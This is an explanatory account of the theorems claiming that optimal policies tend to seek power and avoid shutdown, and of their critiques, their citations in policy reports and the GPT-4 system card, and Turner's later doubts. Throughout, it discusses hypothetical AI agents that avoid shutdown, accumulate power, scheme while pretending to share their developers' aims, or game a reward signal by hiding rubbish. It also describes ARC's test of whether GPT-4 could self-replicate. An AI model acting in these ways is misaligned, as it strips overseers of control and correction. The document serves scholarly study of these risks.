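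Turner and Tadepalli gave arguments, but no proofs, about real learning algorithms. DQN, one of the algorithms in the SafeLife tests, scored zero on the game in published experiments, so it never picked up the first key. They inferred that changing the weights could not affect DQN, because it never collected anything the weights applied to. DQN therefore can't be retargeted away from the first room. They thought Go-Explore probably could be, since this newer algorithm had solved the game.

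Between the two, they imagined an algorithm able to explore three more rooms, where it can get a sword. If it stays in the first room, they reasoned, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make it leave. But they also listed finishing with both a sword and a key as a possible outcome, and assumed all the weights are positive. Both items together are then worth more than the key alone, so an agent that could collect both would leave under every weighting, without any swap.

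Turner and Tadepalli speculated from these cases that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since a useful training method has to work for many different tasks. They concluded that trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world once reinforcement learning is good enough. They argued that the agents of the time were harmless because they could not learn such complicated behaviour. The conclusion also assumes that a highly trained agent pursues internal goals and that different rewards would instil different goals. Turner and Tadepalli labelled this as speculation too, and cited in a footnote Turner's new argument that reward need not become a trained agent's goal.

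### A family of agents and a single agent

Even if a training process is retargetable, the theorem only describes what happens as its parameter varies, and a single trained agent comes from one setting of that parameter. In the example with four outcomes, a maximiser that gives shutdown a utility of 3 always shuts down, even though 18 of the other goals would have kept the robot on.

In the comments on markov's forum post *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), CarolusRenniusVitellius argued that the theorems are about an ensemble of agents. In their view, the theorems show that agents chosen at random from the ensemble will usually seek power, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent probably will.

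The commenter's example was a game of up to T steps in which the agent can stop or continue at each step. Each reward function rewards stopping at exactly one step. If T is a million, more than 99.9% of these reward functions make it optimal to continue past step 436. But a designer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can choose the reward function for stopping there, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this to be difficult. The commenter added that a room with a few extra atoms has vastly more possible states than the same room without them, yet nobody would expect a trained agent to prefer it for that reason.

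Jannes Elstner, who had written the website's article on the theorems, agreed as far as Turner's own work was concerned. He preferred to say that the parameter belongs to the training procedure rather than the agent. Turner and Tadepalli likewise treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. Either way, the count applies to a single agent only with a further claim about how its parameter was chosen. Designers don't draw rewards from an orbit at random, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements steer a model towards behaviour they like.

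### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered how training affects power-seeking. Both worked at DeepMind, and Victoria Krakovna had earlier developed relative reachability. They accepted that training shapes an agent's goals, but pointed out that it does so only through the situations that come up in training, which leaves open what the agent wants in other situations.

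"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" divides states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the visited states are the best available. For example, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game that rewards it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit everything the agent did. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

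Suppose the trained agent is in a new state where one action shuts it down and all others keep it on. Neither the shutdown state nor any other state the agent can still reach came up in training. Swapping the rewards of these states therefore doesn't change how well the goal fits the training, so the resulting goal is still in the set. This meets the condition that every swap must produce an allowed parameter, so Krakovna and Kramar can apply the 2022 theorem to this much smaller set of goals.

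Each swap exchanges the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. The agent visits the shutdown state only once. It can visit the other state many times, and these visits, discounted for delay, add up to V. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least V times the other reward. When V is more than 1, the swap makes staying on better. If n states have a V of more than 1, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, leaving ties aside.

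If the agent needs k steps to reach a room where it can then stay, and the discount rate is γ, then V is γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). This is above 1 for any room up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent therefore has more swaps available and avoids shutdown for a larger share of goals.

Much of this result depends on how the model rewards shutdown. In the 2021 theorem, an agent that shut down kept collecting the shutdown state's reward at every step, but here it collects that reward only once. Suppose γ is 0.9, the only alternative to shutdown is a room one step away, and both rewards are independent draws between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then optimal only if its reward is more than ten times the room's, which happens 5% of the time, although the theorem by itself would allow 50%. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. This excludes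 tasks that penalize the agent for every step, which designers often use to encourage speed. If every state that keeps the agent on has a negative reward, ending the episode can be optimal.

Krakovna and Kramar's other assumptions concern the agent. It has to learn a goal, which they treat as equivalent to a reward function, and act optimally on it. This brings back the optimality assumption that the 2022 paper had dropped. The agent must also be unable to return from the new state to any state it knows from training. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a delivery robot that finds an off switch in an unfamiliar corridor but could return to its usual route. They listed these assumptions as simplifications they hoped later work would relax.

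The most important assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Strictly speaking, nobody can draw uniformly from an unlimited set of reward functions, but the argument only requires that swapping the rewards of two unfamiliar states doesn't change how likely a goal is to be learned.

This narrows the gap between the family and the single agent. The designer's reward function and the agent's behaviour in training are now both fixed, so pointing out that designers choose rewards carefully does not answer the argument. The remaining family consists of the goals this one agent might have learned, and if the symmetry assumption holds, the count becomes a probability for that agent. Both participants in the forum exchange considered this an improvement. The commenter found a random draw more plausible as a model of how an agent behaves in new situations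 than of how designers choose rewards, though still not very realistic.

The commenter also objected that the result depends on the new situation having one way to end and many ways to continue, and that a thousand final states would weaken it. That would be a serious problem if shutdown gave reward at every step, as in the example with the action log. It matters less here for a patient agent, because a one-time reward can rarely match one that the agent can collect repeatedly.

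The commenter had also doubted at first that the theorem would hold for goals stored in a neural network of fixed size, because the number of possible goals would then not grow with the number of states. Elstner replied that the proof needs only some inputs the agent has not seen, and that a network that takes in images will have many of them. The commenter largely agreed, but then raised inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some of the solutions that fit its training data over others. Any such bias among the compatible goals invalidates the count. What a neural network learned about familiar images affects the values it assigns to similar new ones, so exchanging the values of two unfamiliar images may turn a goal that training would readily produce into one that it almost never would.

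CoinRun itself is evidence of such a bias. Under a uniform draw, most goals that fit the training would assign arbitrary rewards to the states of a new level, and few would send the agent to the end. The trained agent went there anyway because it had carried over a simple pattern from training. An agent with the goal of reaching the end would also have a reason to avoid being switched off before it got there. This follows from the goal itself, without counting how many other goals fit the training.

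## How the theorems were cited in risk arguments and policy documents

People writing about AI risk began citing the theorems before Turner and colleagues published them at a conference. Carlsmith cited the 2019 draft in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and argued in six steps that some future AI systems will seek power over people and that this could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

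The footnote is in his discussion of instrumental convergence. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or business strategy, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. If such a system plans in pursuit of flawed objectives, he expected it by default to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. His basic reason was that power helps achieve objectives "almost by definition". The footnote reads: "For a formal version of a similar argument, see Turner et al (2019)."

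Carlsmith's citation is accurate, but the theorems don't establish his hypothesis. Turner and colleagues define POWER as an average ability to achieve goals, so having more of it is useful on average by definition. Carlsmith also suggested thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, which is close to what the theorems count. But the 2019 draft covered only environments in which each action has one possible outcome, while his hypothesis is a prediction about real machines. He called it an empirical claim and described a possible exception, a system running an electrical grid that should supply two towns. The system plans carefully to supply only one of them, but never considers plans that involve gaining power. The theorems can't rule out this system, because they assume an agent that overlooks no useful plan.

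He also wanted to avoid modelling agents as maximisers of a utility function, which is how the theorem models them, so his argument would lose little without the footnote. He gave more space to an OpenAI experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although the reward depended only on who could see whom. He still listed this part of the argument among the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead, and philosophers have since questioned his inference that machines would seek power because it is useful.

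Ngo, Chan and Mindermann gave the theorems a larger role in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback could produce systems that pursue the wrong goals by seeking power, and sought to support this argument with machine-learning research. In a revised version, they credited Turner and colleagues with a "formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis". They explained that optimal policies for random reward functions tend to move to states with high average value in a wide class of environments, and that the results extend to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn internal goals.

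This is mostly right, and it keeps the important conditions that the policies are optimal, the rewards are random and not every environment qualifies. Ngo and colleagues also noted that a machine sent to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has fetched it, so they focused on long-term goals. That fits the mathematics, because the general result about shutdown requires a very far-sighted agent.

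The extension to agents that learn internal goals is harder to defend. It comes from Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the agent's behaviour in training. Ngo and colleagues themselves expect training to favour some goals, such as simple ones. They also suggest that an agent might come to value resources for their own sake, because so many tasks reward acquiring them. If they are right about training, the counting argument doesn't apply, and the case for power-seeking has to come from their account of how training shapes goals. At most, the theorems support the first of three claims in their section on power, that many goals give an agent a reason to seek power. They argue separately for the other two, that training would reinforce such goals and that the resulting systems could take control.

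### The GPT-4 system card

In March 2023, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 with a system card, a document about the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. OpenAI wrote in the card, which is part of *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that "power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents". It cited the 2021 and 2022 theorems and the result by Krakovna and Kramar, which had just appeared.

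As worded, the claim is too strong. It omits the condition that the environment must have the right symmetry. Without that condition it can be false, as in the game where playing on leads only to a coin toss and dying at once is optimal for four of the six possible goals. "Optimal" also does not fit "many types of agents". For example, the robot that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility usually stays on, but staying on is not optimal for it. "Most reward functions" means most of those that result from reshuffling rewards among states. OpenAI did not choose GPT-4's training signal that way, but trained the model to predict the next word of internet text and then to produce answers that human raters preferred.

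Turner's own summaries were nearly as brief, so someone who had read only the abstracts could have written OpenAI's sentence in good faith. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an abstract of the work with Tadepalli. The abstract describes the earlier result as showing that, in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power, but omits the symmetry condition. It also mentions a range of very different decision procedures that "incentivize agents to seek power".

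OpenAI used the claim to explain why it wanted to test GPT-4 for power-seeking. This is a modest use, since a plausible concern is enough to justify a test. Omohundro and Bostrom, whom OpenAI cited one sentence earlier, had already raised such a concern without theorems.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, carried out the test on early versions of the model. It connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The Center tested whether this system, given a small amount of money and access to cloud computing, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. It found the versions it tested ineffective at this.

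This was a test of ability, whereas the theorems are about which behaviour a goal favours. A model might fail for lack of skill even if its goals favoured seeking power, or pass only because the testers had asked it to try. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the theorems, although OpenAI presented the two together.

### Reports for policymakers

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which researchers wrote for policymakers, refers to "mathematical findings" that many future AI agents could tend to seek power by accumulating resources, interfering with oversight and avoiding deactivation. The researchers added that it was unclear how well the findings would apply to real systems. Of the three behaviours, Turner and colleagues had a theorem only for avoiding deactivation, and they had conjectured that agents would tend to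 accumulate resources.

The full report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with a longer account. Its main claim is that, for capable systems that pursue goals, some mathematical models suggest that "most possible ways to generalise from training inputs" lead to behaviour that seeks power or undermines human control. It cites Krakovna and Kramar for this, and Turner's two papers come next in a list of four with closely related results. So by 2025 the result about trained agents had become the main citation, which makes sense in a report about systems that companies train.

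This is also the most careful of the citations. The report warns that the findings "do not directly imply that control-undermining behaviour is likely in practice". It says they wrongly assume that all ways of generalising from training are equally likely. It adds the more basic problem that researchers do not understand well what it means for a general-purpose model to have goals and cannot observe such goals directly.

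Even so, the informal explanation goes beyond the mathematics in two places. The first is the reason it gives for the results, that the system has an incentive to evade an overseer who might interfere with its pursuit of its goal. The theorems contain no overseer, only a shutdown state that the agent can choose to enter. To represent a person who tries to switch the agent off, and whom the agent might deceive or resist, a researcher would have to add that person to the model as part of the environment.

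The second is the conclusion that if training produces the "wrong goals", these will disproportionately undermine control. The theorems do not separate right goals from wrong ones. The robot that can shut down or settle in the kitchen, the hall or the garden has 24 possible goals. If its designer wants it in the garden, six of those goals are right, and all six keep it on. Of the 18 wrong goals, 12 keep it on and six shut it down, so wrong goals avoid shutdown less often than right ones. Staying on becomes a problem only if someone wants the robot off, which the count does not measure.

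These slips have little effect on the report's advice, which is that policymakers should prepare for a risk whose likelihood is unknown. Its list of missing evidence includes more realistic mathematical models of behaviour that undermines control, so the report does not seem to treat the existing models as having settled the question.

Two reviews from 2024 made weaker claims. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only three papers specifically about power-seeking tendencies from the companies it covered. It cites Krakovna and Kramar as showing that selection during training is "compatible with power-seeking tendencies persisting". Their theorem is enough to support this, because "compatible" means only that training does not rule such tendencies out.

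Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed arguments for catastrophic risk and cited Turner's 2021 and 2022 papers in a footnote as "attempts to formally prove that various behaviors are instrumentally convergent", which leaves open whether the attempts succeeded. The footnote follows a list of subgoals that includes self-improvement and acquiring resources, neither of which the theorems address directly. In the same section, Bales and colleagues point out that the goals future systems develop matter more than the range of goals for which power would be useful.

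Readers also encounter the theorems indirectly, through reviews of work that cites them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), for example, summarises the arguments of Carlsmith and of Ngo and colleagues in its survey of how people might lose control of AI. To find the conditions of a theorem, a reader of such a review has to follow its references to these arguments, then their references to the theorems. Little is lost in Carlsmith's case, because his argument barely depends on the mathematics, but the argument of Ngo and colleagues depends on it more.

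It is much harder to show that the theorems changed any policy. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists signs that governments took existential risk seriously, including the international summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and the Californian bill SB 1047. He argues that this much attention calls for an equally strong argument, and that the case from power-seeking is not strong enough. Turner later worried about policy resting on unsound arguments. But none of Thorstad's examples depends on a theorem, and politicians could have become concerned about existential risk through Bostrom's writing or public warnings by well-known researchers. The citations show which arguments writers thought respectable enough to present to policymakers, which is weaker evidence of influence.

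### Why a formal paper travelled

*The Basic AI Drives* had made much the same point in plain English in 2008, when Omohundro asked readers to imagine a chess robot that resists being switched off. But Krakovna often sent her DeepMind colleagues to the NeurIPS paper by Turner and his coauthors to explain instrumental goals, especially those who worked on reinforcement learning. She said a formal paper was "a much better reference" for them than Omohundro's. These researchers used MDPs, reward functions and optimal policies in their own work, so they could check the paper's definitions and proofs.

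Publication at the conference also gave the paper authority. Reviewers for a machine-learning conference can judge whether a proof is correct and the result interesting, but not whether future AI systems will behave like optimal policies. Readers who see a peer-reviewed paper cited can easily assume that experts have approved the whole argument about AI risk, when they have approved only the mathematical part.

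The title probably also helped. "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" is a complete sentence, so even someone who sees it only in a reference list reads a claim. That reader won't know the technical meanings of its words. "Optimal" excludes nearly every system trained so far, "tend to" refers to at least half of each orbit, and "power" is an average over goals. The 2019 title had also limited the claim to "farsighted" agents. Turner and colleagues could drop that word because some of their new results hold at every discount rate, but their main result about shutdown still applies only to farsighted agents.

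Krakovna also thought the paper was useful for convincing machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard, and hoped this would help the field coordinate on not building AGI. A simple model is enough to explain why an agent might avoid shutdown, but the difficulty of alignment depends on how reliably designers can give agents the goals they want, which the theorem does not model.

### Proof or illustration

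The reader who had proposed the one-way street saw this problem in 2021 and, in the same online discussion, repeated earlier advice against citing the paper as formal proof of a core alignment argument. The reader thought the title could still give that impression, even though the text warned that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The reader also believed that an influential critic of AI safety had taken an earlier version to be a formal statement of instrumental convergence.

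Turner agreed with the advice but thought it was out of date, because the paper had changed a great deal within a year and its introduction now stressed that the results did not apply to learned policies. He also felt he had hedged his claims more carefully than most, and replied, "At some point, you're hedging too much." When the reader asked for evidence that the conditions held widely, he pointed to noughts and crosses, Pac-Man, the room with the vase and SafeLife. He thought these examples were enough to support speculating that most relevant environments have the required symmetry.

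Later citations support the reader's side of this exchange. OpenAI wrote the GPT-4 system card more than a year after Turner added his caveats, but the card omits them. Caveats in a paper do little to protect people who encounter its result only as a single sentence in another document.

There is still a good case for citing the theorems as an illustration. LeCun and Zador thought machines would have no survival instinct. A single example is enough to answer them: an agent with no such instinct still avoids shutdown, because shutdown would keep it from reaching its reward. The theorems show that this behavior is not peculiar to one goal. This reply does not depend on real systems being optimal or their environments being symmetrical.

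A formal model also makes disagreement easier. The criticism in *International AI Safety Report* is specific because Krakovna and Kramar had stated their assumption about which goals training produces. The same criticism would be much harder to make of the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, because that claim leaves the assumption unstated.

### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was the first author of the 2016 paper that put side effects on the research agenda. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticised pessimists for treating the case for power-seeking as settled. He argued that they mistake a vague conceptual argument about incentives, with many hidden assumptions, for "definitive proof". In his experience, clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out to be wrong, and it is very hard to predict from first principles how a model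 will generalise across millions of environments.

The hidden assumption that most concerned Amodei was that an AI system single-mindedly pursues one narrow, coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers had found models to be psychologically much more complex. The theorems make the single-goal assumption explicit, since each agent has exactly one reward function and, in the 2021 version, maximises it perfectly. The assumptions are therefore no longer hidden, but they are also easier to reject. Amodei still includes AI systems that develop unpredictable or misaligned goals among the main risks in the essay, and thinks that training could produce such goals in messier ways than the simple argument suggests.

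Readers of the essay disagreed about how much his objection shows. One replied that the incentives are real and help explain economics, biology and computer security, so the good behaviour of current models is not a refutation. This reader thought a system without any such tendency would be too weak for the most ambitious uses, or would soon lose out to a stronger system that had it.

Another reader defended him with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing a piece of software, and still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximise the probability that the code exists. People often respond to arguments this way, accepting the logic and carrying on as before. The theorems describe what a goal would favour if an agent pursued it consistently. They don't settle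 whether trained systems pursue goals like that, which is what the readers disagreed about.

The table compares the claims for which writers cited the theorems.

| Source | Claim | Do the theorems support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Power is useful for achieving objectives | Yes, in a simple model; his prediction about real systems needs other evidence |
| Ngo and colleagues | Many goals give a reason to seek power | Yes, for optimal policies in suitable environments; for trained agents, only if training has no preference among the goals that fit |
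| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents | Not as worded; the conditions are missing |
| Bales and colleagues | Others have attempted formal proofs of instrumental convergence | Yes |
| *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* | Training is compatible with power-seeking | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Most ways of generalising from training lead to power-seeking | For avoiding shutdown, and only under an assumption that the report itself rejects |

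## Alex Turner's later doubts about his own theorems

Richard Ngo, who later cited the theorems in his own work on alignment, was one of their early critics. He and Turner argued about the theorems online when they still covered only optimal policies. Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent came about. If a highly intelligent planner had no goals yet, training it on a random reward function probably would give it such goals. But a neural network that starts with random parameters would probably settle into mediocre behavior and never learn anything worth calling a goal. Ngo also argued that because developers control the rewards throughout training, an agent might become intelligent without developing large-scale ambitions.

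Turner replied that he had mostly been discussing optimal policies, and agreed that the path training takes also matters. Ngo then said it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He argued that if evolution had found the optimal policy for human reproduction, people would probably be born knowing enormous amounts of information, but that knowing this doesn't help predict what people do.

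Turner disagreed. He argued that researchers often use learning algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so anyone whose safety proposal fails under that policy needs a good explanation of why real training would stop short of it. Optimal behaviour is also easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour. He compared his model to the spherical cow in the physicists' joke about simplification. One can start with a sphere and then work out which differences from a real cow matter.

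Ngo answered that the convergence proofs work for agents that keep a separate table entry for every state, not for neural networks. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the strategy game StarCraft but was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world. He argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power. In his version of the joke, Turner had made the cow infinitely heavy, and what looked like a cow rolling downhill was really the hill falling into a black hole.

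Turner conceded part of this. If some convoluted series of actions would turn an agent into a god, taking them would be optimal for most goals, but it would be bad reasoning to predict that a real agent will find them. He thought shutdown was different. For most goals, people can already see better plans than shutting down, so a smarter agent should see them too. He couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening move in chess, but he could predict that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves.

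This is a reasonable answer to the worry about infinite computing power, but it assumes that the agent has a goal and is looking for ways to achieve it. Ngo still objected to that assumption. The goals that agents learn may be very different from the reward functions used to train them. Perhaps neural networks easily learn to follow rules and hardly ever learn to plan for outcomes. If so, agents trained on almost any reward function could do well without seeking power. Turner agreed that this was important, but remained "highly skeptical" that his idealised theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

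Turner had come close to Ngo's distinction between what is optimal, which his theorems were about, and what agents learn. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he complained that LeCun, Zador and their opponents should have been debating the probability that seeking power is optimal. In brackets he added an alternative, the probability that an agent learns to seek power.

Turner later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been "very right" and that he had made "a serious error" in not listening to Ngo, which made his own work much less impactful.

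### The summer of 2022

Turner had already begun to change his mind when he submitted his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, on 23 June 2022. A few months earlier, Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, had asked him why neuroscientists don't stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. Evolution can't have prepared people for that temptation, yet most people who understand it don't want to give in to it. Pope thought the explanation might show how to train AI systems with stable values. Turner gave this about a 5% chance of being a fairly short path to solving alignment, which he considered high enough to stake some of his reputation on.

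In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, his retrospective from the same summer, Turner tried to work out why he had stayed with power-seeking for so long. In 2019, Daniel Filan had suggested that he build an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. The idea made him uncomfortable, and he told himself it made more sense to read more papers first. He had also worried a lot about being "defensible against criticism". Theorems suit someone with that worry because a critic who finds no error in the proof has to argue that the result doesn't matter.

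Victoria Krakovna asked Turner in the comments why he wished he had stopped sooner. As a test, he imagined someone looking back and saying that alignment might never have been solved without his work on power-seeking, which sounded to him like something that would not happen. Krakovna found it plausible, because researchers might use his formal definitions to build systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within a safe set of options. Neither of them described a design that would need the theorems. Turner admitted that his test could make almost any research look small, but he thought it was fair in this case.

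### What reward does during training

Turner published the argument behind his change of mind on 25 July 2022, in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. It is about policy-gradient algorithms, a family that includes PPO, one of the algorithms in the SafeLife experiments. These algorithms train a neural network that takes in what the agent perceives and gives a probability for each action. After the agent acts, the algorithm changes the network's parameters w by roughly

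Δw = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. α is the step size, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Reward enters the formula only through A, so it determines how far the parameters move and whether the action becomes more or less likely.

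Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the network has one parameter, w, for each of two actions, grabbing the rubbish and ignoring it, and picks each action with a probability proportional to e^w. If both parameters start at 0, the robot has a 0.50 chance of grabbing the rubbish. When it does and the trainer presses the button, that chance rises to 0.62, with α at 0.5 and A at 1.

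In a larger network, the update strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Those were probably about the rubbish, the gripper and the bin. The robot was not making plans about the button, so the update doesn't strengthen any. Thousands of presses could therefore produce a robot that clears up rubbish very reliably and has no interest in reward.

The robot might later learn what the button does. Its training has given it a tendency to deal with rubbish, and pressing the button repeatedly would train it to press buttons instead. If it cares about clearing up rubbish and can foresee this, it has a reason to leave the button alone, whereas an agent that wanted reward would try to seize it. Turner thought most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason, because they already care about other things and can see that addiction would change them.

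He considered two counterarguments. One relies on the convergence proofs that he had used against Ngo. In those proofs, a large reward anywhere in the environment gradually raises the estimated value of the states that lead to it, until the agent heads for the reward from any starting point. If people learned like that, Turner wrote, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually make everyone travel there to take it. The proofs assume conditions that the real world doesn't meet. For example, they require the agent to try every action at least once, and a real agent that did so would quickly destroy itself.

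The other argument is that training selects for high reward, so it should select for agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly care about other things.

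### The premise that this removes

In the theorems, the reward function is both something a designer gives the agent and the goal that the finished agent pursues. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the 2019 post in which Turner and Logan Smith explained the first theorems, combines these roles by averaging over reward functions "which we might give an agent" and then assuming that the agent acts optimally for the one it gets. Turner's later essay separates the two roles.

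The robot that can shut down, settle in A or settle in B illustrates the problem for the proof. Suppose the rewards are 1 for shutdown, 2 for A and 3 for B, and the robot happens to settle in A in every training episode. It is optimal to stay on and go to B. If the rewards for shutdown and B are swapped, it is optimal to shut down. The theorem therefore counts one reward function in favor of staying on and the other in favor of shutting down. But the robot never receives the reward for shutdown or B in training, so every update is the same in both cases. Given the same random choices, it ends up with exactly the same network. Swapping the rewards reverses the optimal policy, as the proof requires, but doesn't change the trained policy.

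The trained robot's response to an off switch it found later therefore depends on how its network generalises from episodes that all ended in A. With only three outcomes, more exploration would remove this dependence, because the robot would eventually try all three and learn which was best. But in a large environment, an agent sees only a tiny share of the possible states, and most of the swaps counted in the theorem are between states it has never visited.

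The theorem is still true as a statement about reward functions. Turner gave up the inference from "most reward functions make this optimal" to "most training runs produce agents that do this". Krakovna and Kramar tried to justify the same inference by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the agent's training, but that is a separate assumption that needs its own evidence.

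### Disclaimers, a note and a memo

When Turner announced the 2022 paper with Tadepalli on his website, he wrote that the 2021 paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly". He thought the newer paper made it less strongly, partly because he had revised that paper after changing his mind. Even so, he had been reluctant to share the result because he felt it would add to the confusion about AI systems as utility maximisers. He also added disclaimers to the 2021 paper, which he said made it "at least passable" in this respect.

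On 16 May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to its "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and expected the post to harm the intuitions of readers who had not already absorbed his 2022 essay. He recommended the 2022 paper as follow-up work that treats reward functions more realistically.

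In March 2024 Turner, by then at Google DeepMind, published *Many arguments for AI x-risk* (existential risk) *are wrong*, a memo he had written for a retreat. He quoted Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that tries to maximise a reward signal. Turner called this nonsense and wrote that nobody had ever trained an artificial system that intentionally did so. He said that because of this idea he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both of his conference papers.

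In the memo, Turner mainly criticised a different counting argument, about AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing their own. According to this argument, many more possible goals lead to such scheming than to honest behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner answered with an example from a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained a neural network to add such pairs, using only 992 examples. The number of functions that give the right answer for all 992 is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008, and almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong. By the same counting logic, one would expect the network to memorise its examples and be unable to add other pairs, but networks trained on this problem do learn to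 add them.

This is a serious problem for any attempt to use counting to apply the power-seeking theorems to training. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, applied to addition, would give the same wrong prediction. But the example can't show which way the real bias runs when a network learns goals, and Turner did not claim that it could. He wrote that he was removing one argument for scheming, not arguing that alignment is easy.

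Evan Hubinger, a researcher who had defended such arguments, agreed that counting functions is not valid. He said he had always meant to count settings of a network's parameters, or to weight possible programs by their simplicity. Many more parameter settings may implement a simple function than a complicated one, so counting them need not predict that networks only memorise. Turner thought parameter settings were much better to count, and cited some evidence that the share of settings that implement a function is a good guide to how often training finds it. But he argued that nobody understands these settings well enough to say what share of them would lead to scheming. In a comment on another post, Turner wrote that counting arguments are not valid unless grounded in "the neural net prior", meaning the tendency of networks to learn some functions more readily than others.

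In the memo, Turner also wrote that the mistake mattered outside research. Lobbyists, activists and researchers were in Washington asking for new policies, and he believed that some of their proposals rested on unsound arguments. He did not name a proposal that depended on his own theorems. He still supported testing models for autonomous power-seeking and requiring decisive countermeasures if a test found it, but he opposed legislating as if the tests would probably find it. He worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, competitive pressure to automate decisions, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power among those who own the systems.

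Turner was still torn about the papers in October 2024. He was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, and of having precisely defined ideas that people had discussed only informally. But he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, so that it would stop misleading people into treating optimal policies as a practical guide to what reinforcement learning will produce.

### Replies to the argument about reward

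The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* refers to an objection by the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner's argument is about model-free algorithms, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions and can then search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, so predicted reward does work as its goal. If it searches well, the theorems about optimal policies are a more reasonable approximation of its behaviour.

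Turner accepted part of this. In September 2023 he added a notice that the essay was about model-free policy-gradient algorithms. He also agreed that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, maximises reward by design. But he did not think real systems become more like AIXI as they improve, and he expected his main lessons to apply to many model-based systems too. He guessed that the answer depends on how much of an agent's computation is search done while choosing an action.

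Another reader argued that an agent doesn't need to find a reward button for training to favour reward-seeking. Rewards are never perfect, so even in ordinary training, getting reward differs slightly from doing the task. Suppose the robot sweeps rubbish under a rug, and the trainer sees a clean floor and presses the button. Over many such episodes, a robot that works out what will make the trainer press the button earns more reward than one that only tries to clear up rubbish. This objection is harder to avoid than Gwern's because it applies to model-free training too. But it doesn't show that training will find the policy that earns more, or that such a robot cares about the button for its own sake, since the robot could instead have learned that hiding rubbish is part of the job.

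Turner found a flaw in his essay. He had argued that an agent learns to care about other things before it learns what reward is, so thoughts about reward come too late to become its main motive. But language models read about reward in their training text before reinforcement learning begins. They may already be considering what would earn reward at the first update, which could strengthen that habit. Turner wrote in 2025 that he had not realised this three years earlier, and that he now thought reward-seeking was more likely. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce an agent that pursues its reward signal above everything else.

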